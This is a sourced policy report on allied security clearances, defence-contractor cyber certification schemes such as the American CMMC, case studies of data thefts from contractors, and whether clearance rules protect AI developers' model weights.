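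American officials wanted Japan to have consistent rules for protecting secrets across its government. In 2013 Japan's parliament passed a law on secrets about defence, diplomacy, spying and terrorism. It required vetting for officials and contractors who handled these secrets, and raised the maximum sentence for leaking them to ten years. Supporters argued that partners would share more if they trusted Japan to keep their secrets. Many journalists and lawyers feared that the government would use the law to hide embarrassing information, and large crowds protested.

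Japan's 2013 law did little to help a company that needed, for example, a partner government's secret assessment of threats to power grids. Japanese companies complained that without recognised clearances they could not join some foreign projects and meetings. A law passed in May 2024 extended vetting to people, including company employees, who handle sensitive government information about critical infrastructure and supply chains. It took effect a year later.

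Japan has since gained access to more joint work, but it is hard to know how much of this resulted from the laws. Japan and the United States agreed to develop an interceptor for hypersonic missiles together days after parliament passed the 2024 law, but they had announced the plan in 2023. In April 2024 the AUKUS countries said they were considering working with Japan on advanced technology, but Japan did not gain their licence exemption.

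Japan gained some of its most important access before either law. It began developing a missile interceptor with the United States in 2006 and chose the American F-35 fighter in 2011. The reforms may have allowed American officials to release more within such projects, but outsiders cannot check because Japan's ceilings are secret.

### India advanced without an alliance

India has no defence treaty with the United States and has long bought many of its weapons from Russia. The United States imposed sanctions on India after its nuclear tests in 1998 and lifted them in 2001. In January 2002 the two governments signed a general agreement to protect military secrets.

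The agreement let the United States share secrets with the Indian government and state-owned companies, but it did not cover private industry. If an American company wanted a private Indian manufacturer to make a classified part, the two governments had no agreed procedure for clearing the manufacturer and sending it the drawings. They added one in December 2019 through an industrial security annex.

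The 17-year delay seems to have had more to do with India's arms industry and its relations with the United States than with Indian security. India had opened its arms industry to private companies only in 2001, so few of them could have used an annex in 2002. By 2019 these companies were stronger, the Indian government wanted more weapons built at home, and both countries were more worried about China. The United States had already named India a "major defense partner" in 2016 and agreed in 2018 to supply more advanced secure communications equipment.

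The annex made access possible but did not guarantee contracts. The best-known later project, a 2023 plan to build American fighter engines in India, involves the state-owned company Hindustan Aeronautics, so it is weak evidence that the annex has helped private companies.

### What moves a country up?

Better security helps an ally get access, but it explains less than one might expect. Japan obtained the F-35 before it reformed its laws. Finland and Sweden had protected NATO information for years as partners, but became members only after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Their governments and NATO had changed their minds about membership, while the two countries' physical security and vetting were presumably much the same. The surveys of foreign security showed that American officials have also released secrets to countries they knew fell short of the American standard for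 protecting them.

A shared threat fits these cases better. The threat from Russia led Finland and Sweden to join NATO, while North Korean missiles and Chinese power gave the United States reasons to work with Japan. Concern about China also helps explain why the United States worked more closely with India. But a shared threat does not determine an ally's tier. South Korea has faced a hostile nuclear-armed neighbour for years and was still in Tier B of the intelligence list, while distant New Zealand was in Tier A.

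Political closeness and history better explain New Zealand's place. But such ties don't guarantee access either. Canada did not get the AUKUS exemption, and the United States expelled Turkey, a NATO member, from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system, the S-400. That same year the United States signed the industrial annex with India, which had also ordered the S-400. Turkey posed a different risk because it was about to operate F-35s near Russian radars that could have collected data on them, while India had no F-35s.

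Industrial need seems to affect what kind of access an ally gets more than how much. It explains why India needed an annex, why Japan extended clearances to more companies and why AUKUS needed a licence exemption. Under American policy, economic benefit alone cannot justify releasing a secret, so a release that would help a company win a contract must also serve some military or political purpose.

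A government can improve its chances of getting access by passing better security laws and granting its companies clearances, but it also needs a partner with a reason to share. The highest tiers of access are harder to earn this way. Japan has passed two major laws and works with the United States on some of its most advanced weapons, but it is still outside the Five Eyes.

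## Do allies recognise each other's cyber security certificates for defence contractors?

Allies mostly do not recognise each other's cyber security certificates for defence contractors. The United States accepts Britain's assurance that a British company can guard SECRET drawings, but it does not accept a British certificate for the network where the same company keeps unclassified drawings. Canada may accept an American certificate, but the United States does not accept Canadian ones.

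Facility clearances cover only classified work, so they leave out a lot of sensitive design data that is unclassified. Engineers keep this data on ordinary company networks that also carry their email. A thief who collected enough drawings of a submarine's valves and pumps could learn a good deal about the submarine without opening a classified file. AI developers also keep their model weights on unclassified company networks.

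The United States treats such drawings as controlled unclassified information. This information is not classified, but a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect it. Before a presidential order created this category in 2010, American agencies used more than 100 markings for such material. Allies have their own categories, such as Canada's "specified information".

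### How the American certification works

For years the Pentagon mostly took contractors' word that they met its cyber security standard. In 2019 it announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to change this. According to the rule that set up the current version, the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), government assessors had examined only 357 companies, while the Pentagon expected 8,350 medium-sized and large companies to need an independent assessment. It therefore planned to leave most of the work to private assessors.

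The scheme has three levels. Level 1 protects federal contract information, which is unpublished information that a company receives or produces under a government contract. Levels 2 and 3 protect controlled unclassified information, and their requirements come from standards written by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Level | Requirements | Who assesses under the full plan | What new contracts could require in late 2026 |
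|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | the company, every year | self-assessment |
| 2 | 110 | the company or a private assessor, depending on the contract, every three years | self-assessment |
| 3 | the same 110 and 24 more, against the most capable attackers | government assessors, every three years | nothing at this level |

A company must meet all 15 requirements at Level 1. At Level 2 it can win a contract with a score of at least 80%, as long as it has met the most critical requirements and closes the remaining gaps within 180 days. At every level, a company official must affirm each year that the company still complies. That official also decides whether a change to the network is large enough to need a new assessment, according to the Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program (CMMC) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). (The Department of War is the Pentagon's current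 name for itself.)

Self-assessments began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *CMMC in Effect* (2026) set out the rest of the timetable, with independent Level 2 assessments from November 2026, Level 3 a year later and full implementation in November 2028. But on 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), it told its officials to remove independent and Level 3 assessments from requests for bids. Contractors that hold controlled unclassified information must still meet the 110 requirements, but for now they check their own compliance, except where the government selects them for assessment. Skadden's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) warned that false statements could still expose contractors to legal claims.

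Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said that high costs and a severe shortage of assessors were driving small companies out of defence work, according to the news site MeriTalk. The US Small Business Administration estimated that certification could cost a small firm up to about $593,800, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). That is the top of the range, so it is a poor guide to what a typical firm would pay.

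The Pentagon then asked industry for its views. More than half of over 1,100 responses supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), though companies that found the scheme a burden had the most reason to respond. The Cyber AB, which accredits the private assessors and so has a stake in the outcome, replied that the scheme was working and that reform should make it more affordable without weakening the requirements. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that by late October a Pentagon task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps.

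### How the allies' schemes compare

All five countries in the table want to protect unclassified information on contractors' networks, but their requirements differ.

| Country | Underlying standard | Who assesses | What makes it binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NIST 800-171, Revision 2 | the company; private and government assessors if the pause ends | contract clause |
| Canada | a Canadian version of NIST 800-171, Revision 3 | the company at Level 1, an accredited body at Level 2, the defence department at Level 3 | contract clause |
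| Britain | the defence ministry's own standard, Def Stan 05-138 | mainly the company, through a questionnaire; independent assessors also offer a certificate | contract condition |
| Australia | the Essential Eight, a government list of basic defences | the company, with government audits | membership of a defence industry security programme |
| Japan | a defence ministry standard modelled on NIST 800-171 | the company, with government audits | contract clause |

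A Japanese supplier that meets Japan's cyber security standard probably already meets most of the security requirements in an American contract. An Australian supplier may have much more left to do, because Australia's Essential Eight covers a narrower set of measures, such as installing updates and keeping backups.

Canada's scheme is the closest to the American one. Level 1 opened to suppliers in April 2026 and requires a yearly self-assessment against 13 controls, which a well-prepared company can finish in less than an hour. But Canada uses Revision 3 of the NIST standard while the United States still uses Revision 2, and *Canadian CMMC?*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, concluded that this difference made mutual recognition unfeasible for now. The Pentagon intends to adopt Revision 3 eventually. Until then, a Canadian company that follows Revision 3 must find and close any gaps with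 Revision 2 before an American assessment.

Countries also differ in how they treat suppliers that fall short. A British supplier can submit a plan showing how it will improve, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Evaluation of the Canadian Program for Cyber Security Certification* (2026). An American contractor at Level 2 can also fix some gaps later, but only within the 180-day limit. A British pass therefore might not mean that a company already has every measure in place, and American officials would need to know which ones were missing.

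### What recognition exists?

A foreign certificate does not satisfy an American contract. The Pentagon states in its FAQ that the requirements apply to every company working under the contract, "whether domestic or international". While drafting the 2024 rule, it also ruled out partial exemptions from assessment for foreign contractors, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). In May 2025, an official who works on the scheme told a conference, "No reciprocity. Period," according to *Does My International Company Have to Do CMMC?*, a blog post by Summit 7, which sells compliance services.

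However, the Pentagon lets people and organisations of any nationality apply to become assessors if they meet its requirements. Matt Travis, the head of the Cyber AB, gave the example of an Italian assessment firm, which could certify both Italian and American companies. The firm would have to work in English and pass the same checks on foreign ownership as an American firm.

Its staff would also need vetting, which the older system of security agreements can help with. If Italy has a suitable agreement with the United States, the Pentagon can ask the Italian authorities to confirm an assessor's clearance. The United States would then rely on Italy's judgement of the assessor, but not on an Italian government certificate for the company.

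Allied officials can also join some American assessments. The Defense Contract Management Agency's *International Joint Assessment Business Rules* (2025) cover Level 3 assessments, checks on foreign firms that want to become assessors, and the most thorough government reviews of the 110 requirements. If American officials review a Japanese company in this way, Japan can send its own government assessors, provided they have had the same training as the Americans. The Japanese assessors write their notes in English, and Japan provides an interpreter and receives a copy of the report. But the American team leader makes the final decision on each requirement and enters the result in the American database.

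Canada has tried hardest to get full recognition. In 2024 its government told the Pentagon that reciprocity was "paramount", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Canadian government urges DOD to establish reciprocity* (2024). Canada has an unusually strong commercial motive. Public Services and Procurement Canada compared the schemes of the Five Eyes countries and found that only Canada's explicitly aimed to keep foreign defence markets open to domestic companies.

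The Canadian evaluation concluded that the American rule would not allow mutual recognition between governments. Canadian officials were still negotiating with DTSA, a Pentagon agency, to update the two countries' memorandum on industrial security. The update might not help, because the memorandum concerns industrial security in general. Some of the officials interviewed suggested seeking recognition from Britain, Australia, New Zealand or the European Union instead, but another thought the schemes might differ too much.

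In the other direction, Canada may accept an American certificate case by case, according to the Government of Canada's *How to meet Level 1 cyber security certification requirements*. Officials first confirm that the American assessment covered the right systems. For example, a certificate covering only an American radio maker's design office would not be enough if the company planned to store Canadian drawings at its factory. Canada can also check particular controls itself.

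### A British supplier with two customers

Suppose a company in Bristol makes valves for both British and American submarines. An American shipbuilder sends it drawings that are controlled unclassified information, and the British defence ministry sends it drawings of similar sensitivity. In late 2026 the company would typically have to:

- assess its network against the 110 American requirements every three years, report its score to the Pentagon and affirm its compliance every year
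- let American officials assess the network if the Pentagon selects it for a government check
- answer the British ministry's questionnaire, at the level of risk that the ministry has set for the contract
- hold a certificate from Cyber Essentials, the British government's basic cyber security scheme

If the Pentagon brings back independent assessments, the company may also need a certificate from an accredited assessor. The assessor could be British, but would still apply the American standard.

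The company could use much of the same evidence for both customers, such as a list of everyone with an account on its network. But some American requirements could force it to change its systems. If it stores the American drawings with a cloud provider, that provider must meet an American government security baseline or its equivalent, even if the files are encrypted. The company might keep the American drawings on a small separate network so that the American assessment did not cover all its computers.

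The rules also affect the company's suppliers. If the company emails a drawing to a workshop that hardens the valves, the workshop needs an assessment too. If the workshop receives only a paper copy, it doesn't need an assessment, but it must still protect the paper. Once someone there scans the drawing, the workshop's computers have to meet the American requirements.

Passing these assessments doesn't entitle the company to every drawing. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Comply to Compete* (2025) noted that the company cannot receive controlled unclassified information marked NOFORN, which no foreigner may have. It may also need an American export licence, unless an exemption such as the one for AUKUS applies.

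If both customers later sent the company SECRET drawings, British officials would vet it once and the United States could accept the resulting clearance. The company therefore has to duplicate more work for less sensitive drawings than for SECRET ones.

### Why clearances are easier to recognise

Allies can match their classification levels with a table, but unclassified information is harder to match. Britain classifies its sensitive drawings as OFFICIAL, its lowest classification tier, while the United States treats similar drawings as unclassified. American contractors complain that their own government marks controlled unclassified information inconsistently, and a British official would have the same trouble working out which drawings needed American-style protection.

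States have also promised each other much less about unclassified networks, because their security-of-information agreements usually cover only classified material. Britain has therefore generally made no treaty promise to inspect a company's unclassified network for the United States or to report a failure there. Such agreements could also cover unclassified information. The treaty between Canada and Ukraine, for example, includes Canada's PROTECTED information, which is sensitive but not classified.

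Without such promises, the Pentagon relies on the contract. The valve company affirms its own compliance, and its official takes on the legal and contractual risk if the statement is false. If the United States accepted a British certificate instead, the company could argue that it had relied on its government's finding. The Pentagon would then have a weaker claim against the company, and probably none against the British government.

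A standard clause in the contract also gives Pentagon assessors access to a contractor's premises, computer systems and staff, which they do not have under a clearance. For SECRET drawings, they would normally rely on British inspectors and a form that leaves out the company's weaknesses. The Pentagon may therefore know more about how the company protects its unclassified drawings than its SECRET ones.

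Allies have reason to dislike having these results stored in American databases. A detailed assessment of the valve company's network would also show how to attack it, and that network might hold British drawings. In a joint assessment, Britain would get a copy of the report but could not keep the results out of American databases. If the Pentagon recognised British certificates instead, Britain could hold the records itself, but the Pentagon would have to trust findings whose details it might never see.

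### National control or lower costs?

Quality is one argument for national control. Travis thought the Pentagon had deliberately opened its scheme to foreigners rather than negotiate many separate agreements with countries "not on the same level". One set of rules also treats American and foreign bidders alike. If Washington accepted an easier foreign certificate, an American valve maker could fairly complain that its British rival had lower costs.

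National control also lets a government change its rules quickly. The Pentagon suspended its independent assessments in July 2026 without needing any ally's agreement. If it had promised allies mutual recognition of certificates, they would have had to decide at short notice whether an American self-assessment was still good enough.

These arguments are better reasons to be careful about recognition than to refuse it. The United States could recognise certificates only from countries that use the same standard and let American officials watch some of their assessments. It already accepts clearances from allies whose vetting differs from its own, and those clearances cover more sensitive information. The pause has also weakened the argument about quality. For most contracts, the Pentagon now accepts the valve company's own assessment of its network, but would not accept an independent British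 assessment instead. The Pentagon's best answer is that the company's statement uses the American standard and is legally binding.

Separate schemes cost suppliers money, but the amount is hard to measure. In a Canadian consultation in May 2024, 46% of subcontractors expected to invest less than $50,000 in Canadian certification, while 29% of consultants projected $150,000 to $175,000. These forecasts were made before the scheme began and do not show how much a second certificate would add. A company that has already secured its network for one customer should pay less to satisfy another, unless the two standards require different equipment. Small companies suffer most because they spread the cost over fewer contracts.

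Joint assessments could reduce some duplication. If British and American officials examined the valve company together, each government could use the evidence to make its own decision without having to accept the other's certificate. But government teams can visit only a small share of suppliers, and the American rules require at least 90 days' notice for each international assessment. To help thousands of companies, the two governments would have to accept evidence from private assessors or from each other.

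## What do thefts from defence contractors show about the system?

In most of the known thefts from defence contractors, thieves took unclassified data, which no clearance covered. They copied drawings and reports from ordinary company networks, sometimes for months, and seem to have got little from the separate networks that hold classified files. In another case, a company put protected documents on a network where they did not belong, and in two more, a trusted insider took the secrets.

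The table lists six cases by date. Much of the detail about the F-35 and US Navy thefts comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

| Case | Classification of the data | Where it was | Time before anyone noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-35 contractors, reported in 2009 | unclassified, according to officials | contractors' networks | up to two years |
| Edward Snowden, 2013 | up to Top Secret | a US intelligence agency's classified network | about a year |
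| Australian supplier, 2016 | unclassified, but under export controls | the company's network | about four months |
| US Navy contractor, 2018 | unclassified | the company's unclassified network | not public |
| Mitsubishi Electric, 2019 | restricted, one step below "secret" | the company's general network | three months for the intrusion, almost 11 for the loss of defence data |
| Peter Williams, 2022 to 2025 | trade secrets, with any classification not public | a company network with no internet connection | two and a half years |

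### Data that no clearance covered

The United States developed the F-35 fighter with eight partner countries, including Britain, Norway and Turkey. According to *Spies breach Pentagon fighter-jet project* (2009), the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2009 that spies had copied several terabytes of data that might make the aircraft easier to defend against. The Aviationist's *About the hack into the F-35 Lightning II JSF* (2009) described thousands of files on the fighter's electronics, its performance and its system for diagnosing its own faults in flight.

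The data came from the networks of two or three contractors, according to Scientific American's *Unknown hackers steal details on U.S. Joint Strike Fighter project*. The spies did not reach the files on flight controls and sensors, which were on computers with no internet connection. Officials said no classified information had leaked but did not deny the loss of unclassified data. None of the contractors commented publicly, so outsiders cannot tell which sites the spies reached or what clearances those sites held. No partner country left the programme over the theft.

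In July 2016 a hacker broke into an Australian engineering company with about 50 employees and took 30 gigabytes of documents. HRCareer's *Defence theft detailed* placed the company "four levels of subcontracting down" from large contractors such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Even so, it had data on the F-35, a patrol aircraft, a transport aircraft, a guided bomb kit and several Australian naval ships, according to Zeus News' *Secret F-35, P-8, C-130 data stolen in Australian defence contractor hack*.

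The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, learned of the theft in November 2016. iTnews' *Hacked Aussie defence firm lost fighter jet bomb ship plans* reported that the agency's investigators found the intruder had "full, unfettered access" to the company's systems. They suspected a state-backed group. The government disclosed the theft only in October 2017. It stressed that the data was unclassified and that national security was not at risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Officials did not name the company, so it is not known what clearance, if any, it held.

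American arms export rules applied to the stolen documents, but the company could have obtained every export approval it needed without any official inspecting its computers.

The theft from the US Navy contractor was probably more damaging. In January and February 2018, Chinese hackers took 614 gigabytes from a company that worked for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center, which develops submarines and underwater weapons. According to HeraldNet's *China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare*, a reprint of a Washington Post article, the stolen material included signals and sensor data, information about submarine radio rooms, an electronic warfare library and material on Sea Dragon, a secret project to give American submarines a supersonic anti-ship missile.

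*Chinese hackers steal sensitive Navy program data* (Defense News, 2018) reports that the contractor had told the government about the theft, as the rules required. Officials did not name the company. A facility clearance would have made little difference, because it would not have covered the unclassified network.

Officials told the Washington Post that the files could count as classified once someone combined them. Officials usually classify information piece by piece, but a thief can take many related files at once. Suppose one file gives a missile's weight, another the amount of fuel it carries and a third the thrust of its engine. An engineer with all three could estimate the missile's range, even if the range is SECRET and appears in none of them.

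Officials have tried to raise security on ordinary networks through contracts and certificates. Governments could instead classify more information. If the drawings had been classified, the Australian company would have needed a clearance, a separate network and government inspections before receiving them. But a small supplier might not be able to afford this, and governments would have to vet thousands more companies.

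### A company that broke the rules

Mitsubishi Electric makes radars and guided missiles for Japan's defence ministry, which bought about 80 billion yen of equipment from it in the 2020 financial year. For some of this work, the ministry lent the company paper documents classed as requiring careful handling, a level below "secret". *不正アクセスによる個人情報と企業機密の流出可能性について（第3報）* (2020), Mitsubishi Electric's report on the intrusion, states that the company should have kept the documents on paper in a dedicated room. Jiji Press reported that staff had instead made PDF copies and put them on the internal network, which the ministry did not allow.

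Intruders entered the company's network in China on 18 March 2019 and its network in Japan on 3 April. Antivirus software flagged suspicious activity on 28 June, and by 17 July the company believed it had shut the intruders out. It then had to work out what they could have taken. Of the roughly 245,000 computers and servers on the network, 132 showed signs of infection.

On 20 January 2020 the company announced the intrusion and said that no sensitive defence information had leaked. On 7 February it found the defence ministry's documents among the files the intruders could have reached. The first statement may have been honest, but it was wrong, despite almost seven months of investigation. A government that relies on a contractor to report losses can therefore be falsely reassured even if nobody is hiding anything.

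The ministry took almost two more years to assess the damage. In December 2021 it announced that about 20,000 pieces of defence information might have leaked, 59 of which could affect national security, according to Jiji Press's *安保情報含む2万件流出か 三菱電機不正アクセス* (2021). They included a document on high-speed missiles. The ministry reprimanded the company for mishandling three of the documents it had lent.

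An inventory of the document room would probably not have revealed this failure. To find the copies, someone would have had to search the general network, which was not supposed to hold such documents.

Mitsubishi Electric promised stronger security in February 2020, but in November it announced another intrusion, which exposed details of 8,635 of its suppliers' bank accounts, according to the company's *不正アクセスによる情報流出について（調査結果）* (2021). Japan's Ministry of Defense also changed its rules, introducing in April 2022 the cyber security standard that its contractors now follow, according to the ministry's *防衛産業サイバーセキュリティ基準の強化について* (2022).

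### Insiders with permission to be there

Edward Snowden had a Top Secret clearance and worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, an American company that supplied staff to the US National Security Agency in Hawaii. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of classified documents about the surveillance programmes of the United States and its partners. He said he wanted to expose mass surveillance, and in 2020 a US appeals court found that one of the programmes, the bulk collection of phone records, had been illegal.

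The protections around classified contracts did not stop Edward Snowden from taking documents. He had passed his vetting, his employer was a cleared company, and the documents were on a classified network. Some of them were British. In August 2013 a British official told a court that files seized from one journalist's partner contained about 58,000 British intelligence documents. Britain had therefore lost secrets through an employee it had not vetted, at an American contractor it did not oversee.

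USIS, a private company, carried out Snowden's most recent background check in 2011. The US Department of Justice later accused it of certifying about 665,000 background investigations as complete when they were not. In 2015 its parent company gave up at least $30 million in payments to settle the claims. There is no public proof that a careless check explains Snowden's clearance, and a thorough one might have found nothing. But the case suggests that a government and the allies that rely on its vetting can be wrong about how well that vetting was done.

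The best-documented recent case is that of Peter Williams, because he pleaded guilty and prosecutors published many of the details. Williams, an Australian, ran Trenchant, part of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant makes tools for breaking into phones and computers, and sells them only to the US government and selected allies. Between April 2022 and June 2025, he sold eight stolen components of these tools to a broker whose customers include the Russian government. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, the thefts cost the company $35 million. He acknowledged that they had also harmed American and Australian intelligence.

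Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, which protected it well against outsiders, but Williams had access. In October 2024 the company learned that a foreign broker was selling one of its components, and began an inquiry. Williams, who became general manager that month, oversaw the investigator, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025). The inquiry concluded that nobody had broken into the secure network. In June 2025, while the FBI was already investigating, Williams sold another component. He confessed in August when agents confronted him with evidence.

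The Trenchant case shows that a company's own inquiry into a loss can go badly wrong if the thief is senior to the investigator. The case ended only because the FBI investigated separately.

Williams had once worked for the Australian Signals Directorate. The agency declined to say whether he still held a clearance, according to The Nightly's *Peter Williams*. Prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets, which leaves open whether any of the tools were classified. Either way, the failure was in trusting him, because the company had given him access and the network worked as designed.

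No ally is publicly known to have stopped sharing secrets after any of the six cases. Australia later gained the AUKUS licence exemption, and Japan began another missile project with the United States. This suggests that governments are reluctant to stop sharing secrets with a close ally, even though that is the main sanction in their security agreements. But a government could have shared less without announcing it, and several of the thefts involved unclassified data, which such agreements usually don't cover.

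### How reliable are companies' statements about their own security?

After the theft from the Navy contractor, the US defence secretary asked the Pentagon's inspector general to examine how contractors protected unclassified data. Auditors visited nine companies and reported in July 2019 that contractors did not consistently apply the required protections. Some had weak passwords or no second check at login, and some had not fixed known weaknesses in their systems. Pentagon offices had also failed to verify that companies met the requirements, and did not always know which contractors held the data.

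The auditors examined only nine companies and did not choose them at random, so the results cannot show what share of all contractors fell short. However, the same kinds of weakness kept recurring across five audits over about five years, which the inspector general summarised in 2023.

The best check on an attestation is to have an outsider assess the same network. American contractors score themselves against the 110 requirements on a scale from −203 to 110, which goes below zero because they lose several points for missing an important requirement. LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama that worked for the US Navy, gave itself a perfect 110 in 2021. In 2024 government assessors gave it −170. National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026) contrasted the two scores. A difference of 280 points is hard to explain by the network getting worse between the two assessments.

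MORSECORP, another contractor, reported a score of 104 in 2021. The following year, a consultant it hired calculated the score as −142. Despite having this better information, the company left the old score on the official record for almost a year, and corrected it only after the government had demanded documents.

Both companies are known because they got into trouble, so their cases are weak evidence about the average contractor. A fair estimate would require government assessors to check a random sample of self-reported scores and publish the differences. This would be particularly useful now, because most new American contracts again rely on companies' own assessments.

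The US government can punish false statements under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes false claims for payment. Employees and others can also sue on the government's behalf and receive part of the money. The table lists ten settlements over cyber security in defence contracts.

| Date | Organisation | Amount | Main allegation |
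|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Aerojet Rocketdyne | $9 million | misrepresented its compliance with the requirements |
| October 2024 | Pennsylvania State University | $1.25 million | did not apply required protections |
| March 2025 | MORSECORP | $4.6 million | false score and unsuitable cloud services |
| May 2025 | Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million | used a non-compliant network for defence work |
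| July 2025 | Aero Turbine and its private equity owner | $1.75 million | did not apply required protections |
| September 2025 | Georgia Tech Research Corporation | $875,000 | poor protection at a laboratory and a false score |
| December 2025 | Swiss Automation | about $420,000 | poor protection of technical drawings |
| June 2026 | LOGZONE | $507,144 | did not apply required protections |
| September 2026 | Honeywell Aerospace | $2,042,518 | did not meet a contract's requirements |
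| November 2026 | ILC Dover | $13 million | did not meet contracts' requirements |

The ILC Dover settlement is the largest on the list. Its parent company did not admit liability and said it had resolved the problems before settling (Starks, 2026, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*). The Honeywell settlement also resolved allegations without a finding of liability (Shumaker, *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act*). A company might settle because the claim is true or because a trial would cost more.

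The settlements also do not prove that anyone stole data. SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny* noted that a company can be liable for a false certification even without an attack. This helps a government that wants to know whether attestations are reliable, because it can find and punish a false statement before a thief exploits the weakness behind it.

The payments add up to about $42 million over more than four years, a trivial amount compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars the Pentagon spends on contracts each year. A large contractor could treat such a payment as a cost of doing business, but the risk is more serious for small contractors and investors. Mayer Brown (2026) pointed out that a company that bought another contractor's cyber security business also inherited its liability, which gives buyers a reason to check a contractor's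 security before buying.

Whistleblowers started several of these cases, including those against Aerojet Rocketdyne and MORSECORP. Whistleblowers can see things that an inspector on a short visit would miss, such as a manager ignoring a bad test result. But the law protects the US government's money. If a company also held British drawings on the same poorly protected network, Britain would receive no share of the settlement and might learn of the problem from the press.

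### How risk grows along a supply chain

A large weapons programme sends drawings to many companies, and a thief needs to break into only one company that has the right drawings. The theft from the Australian supplier shows that valuable data can reach companies far down the supply chain.

Suppose 100 suppliers each have a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year, and that the risks are independent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true rates. Each supplier has a 98% chance of avoiding a compromise, so the chance that all 100 do is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance that at least one is compromised is therefore about 87%, even though each supplier looks fairly safe on its own.

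Even if every supplier cut its yearly risk from 2% to 1%, the chance of at least one compromise would still be about 63%. To bring that chance down to 10%, each supplier would need a risk of about 0.1%. Sharing the drawings with fewer companies can work better. With 20 suppliers, each still at 2%, the chance would be about 33%.

Compromises at real suppliers are not independent. If 50 suppliers use the same cloud provider, a failure there could expose all 50 at once. This clustering can make a year with no compromise more likely, but it makes the bad years much worse. The calculation also treats every supplier as equally important. A company that makes one bolt may hold a single harmless drawing, while one that assembles the guidance system holds many of the programme's secrets.

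A programme can limit the damage from a theft by giving each supplier only the drawings it needs. Companies can follow this need-to-know rule for unclassified data too. The rule would not have protected everything at the Australian company, which worked on several programmes and may have needed much of what it had.

### Have classified networks done better?

As far as public evidence shows, classified networks have resisted outside intruders better than ordinary ones. The spies who targeted the F-35 reportedly failed to reach files on isolated computers. Japan requires contractors to keep its designated secrets on systems with no outside connection, and its Ministry of Defense inspects how they do so. After intrusions at the steelmaker Kobe Steel and the mapping company Pasco, the ministry reported in *防衛関連企業に対する不正アクセス事案について* (2020) that it had found no designated secrets in the data that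 might have leaked.

Hackers also broke into one of the American government's own systems, an Air Force cloud service, in early 2026 but did not affect classified systems, according to an unnamed source in Associated Press' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026). The intrusion could still have mattered because the service handles logistics, maintenance and personnel data, among other things.

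There is at least one serious exception. In 2010 William Lynn, then US deputy defence secretary, revealed that malicious software from a foreign intelligence agency had spread on classified and unclassified US military networks in 2008. He called it the most significant breach of American military computers up to that time. These were government networks, but contractors' classified systems rely on many of the same protections.

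Defenders of the clearance system can fairly say that it is not at fault for thefts of data it was never meant to cover. If thieves keep targeting unclassified networks, it may be because the classified ones are hard to enter, or because the unclassified ones already hold most of what they want. The Navy contractor's files suggest that the second explanation is sometimes true.

The evidence is also one-sided, because most of the reassurances came from governments that had reason to play down a loss, and thefts of classified data are more likely to stay secret than thefts of ordinary company files. Claims of damage can be unreliable too. In October 2008, the Pentagon's inspector general withdrew a report about possible leaks of classified F-35 technology through BAE because it lacked "sufficient appropriate evidence", according to Defense Industry Daily's *Reports of Cyberthefts From F-35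 Program*.

Some thefts stay secret because nobody notices them. Harold Martin, who worked for a series of American intelligence contractors, took classified material home for about two decades before the FBI arrested him in 2016. Investigators found an enormous collection of documents and computer files in his house and car. A count of known losses at his employers during those years would have missed all of this material.

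## Do today's clearance rules cover an AI developer's model weights?

In the United States, clearance rules do not cover an AI developer's model weights unless the developer made the weights for the government. A facility security clearance protects government information, but commercial weights belong to the company. Even a developer with cleared engineers, a locked room for SECRET documents and a Pentagon contract can keep its weights on a network that no clearance official has a duty to inspect.

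Suppose Norwegian officials worry that an American AI developer's model weights could be stolen, and they ask Washington whether the company has a facility clearance. Washington might truthfully reply that the company is cleared and can store SECRET documents. That reply would apply to only one site, perhaps one floor of an office. It would not cover the data centre where the weights are stored, which could be a thousand miles away.

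The clearance would indirectly give the weights some protection, because American officials would have vetted the company's senior manager and looked at its foreign owners, who could threaten the weights as well as the documents. But the clearance rules do not require anyone to vet an engineer who can copy the weights if that engineer does no classified work.

### What the government may classify

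The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the American rules for classification. Officials may classify information only if it meets four conditions:

- An official with the authority to classify makes the decision.
- The government owns or controls the information, or it was produced by or for the government.
- The information concerns one of eight subjects, such as weapons, intelligence or technology that bears on national security.
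- The official expects its disclosure to damage national security and can describe the damage.

The weights of a leading model could probably meet the last two conditions. An official could say, for example, that a rival state would use the model to find flaws in American military software. The second condition is the obstacle, because the developer trained the model for its own purposes and with its own money. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes the whole policy as a way to protect "government-held information".

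The order does not define "control", so government lawyers might argue that close regulation of a developer amounts to control of its weights. That would be a strained reading, because it would also let officials classify the research of any drug company or bank they regulate. The order also bars officials from classifying information if they have significant doubt about the need, or in order to restrain competition.

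A president could rewrite the order without Congress, but an executive order mainly directs the government and the companies that have agreed to work with it. A president would probably still need a law to impose secrecy on an unwilling developer.

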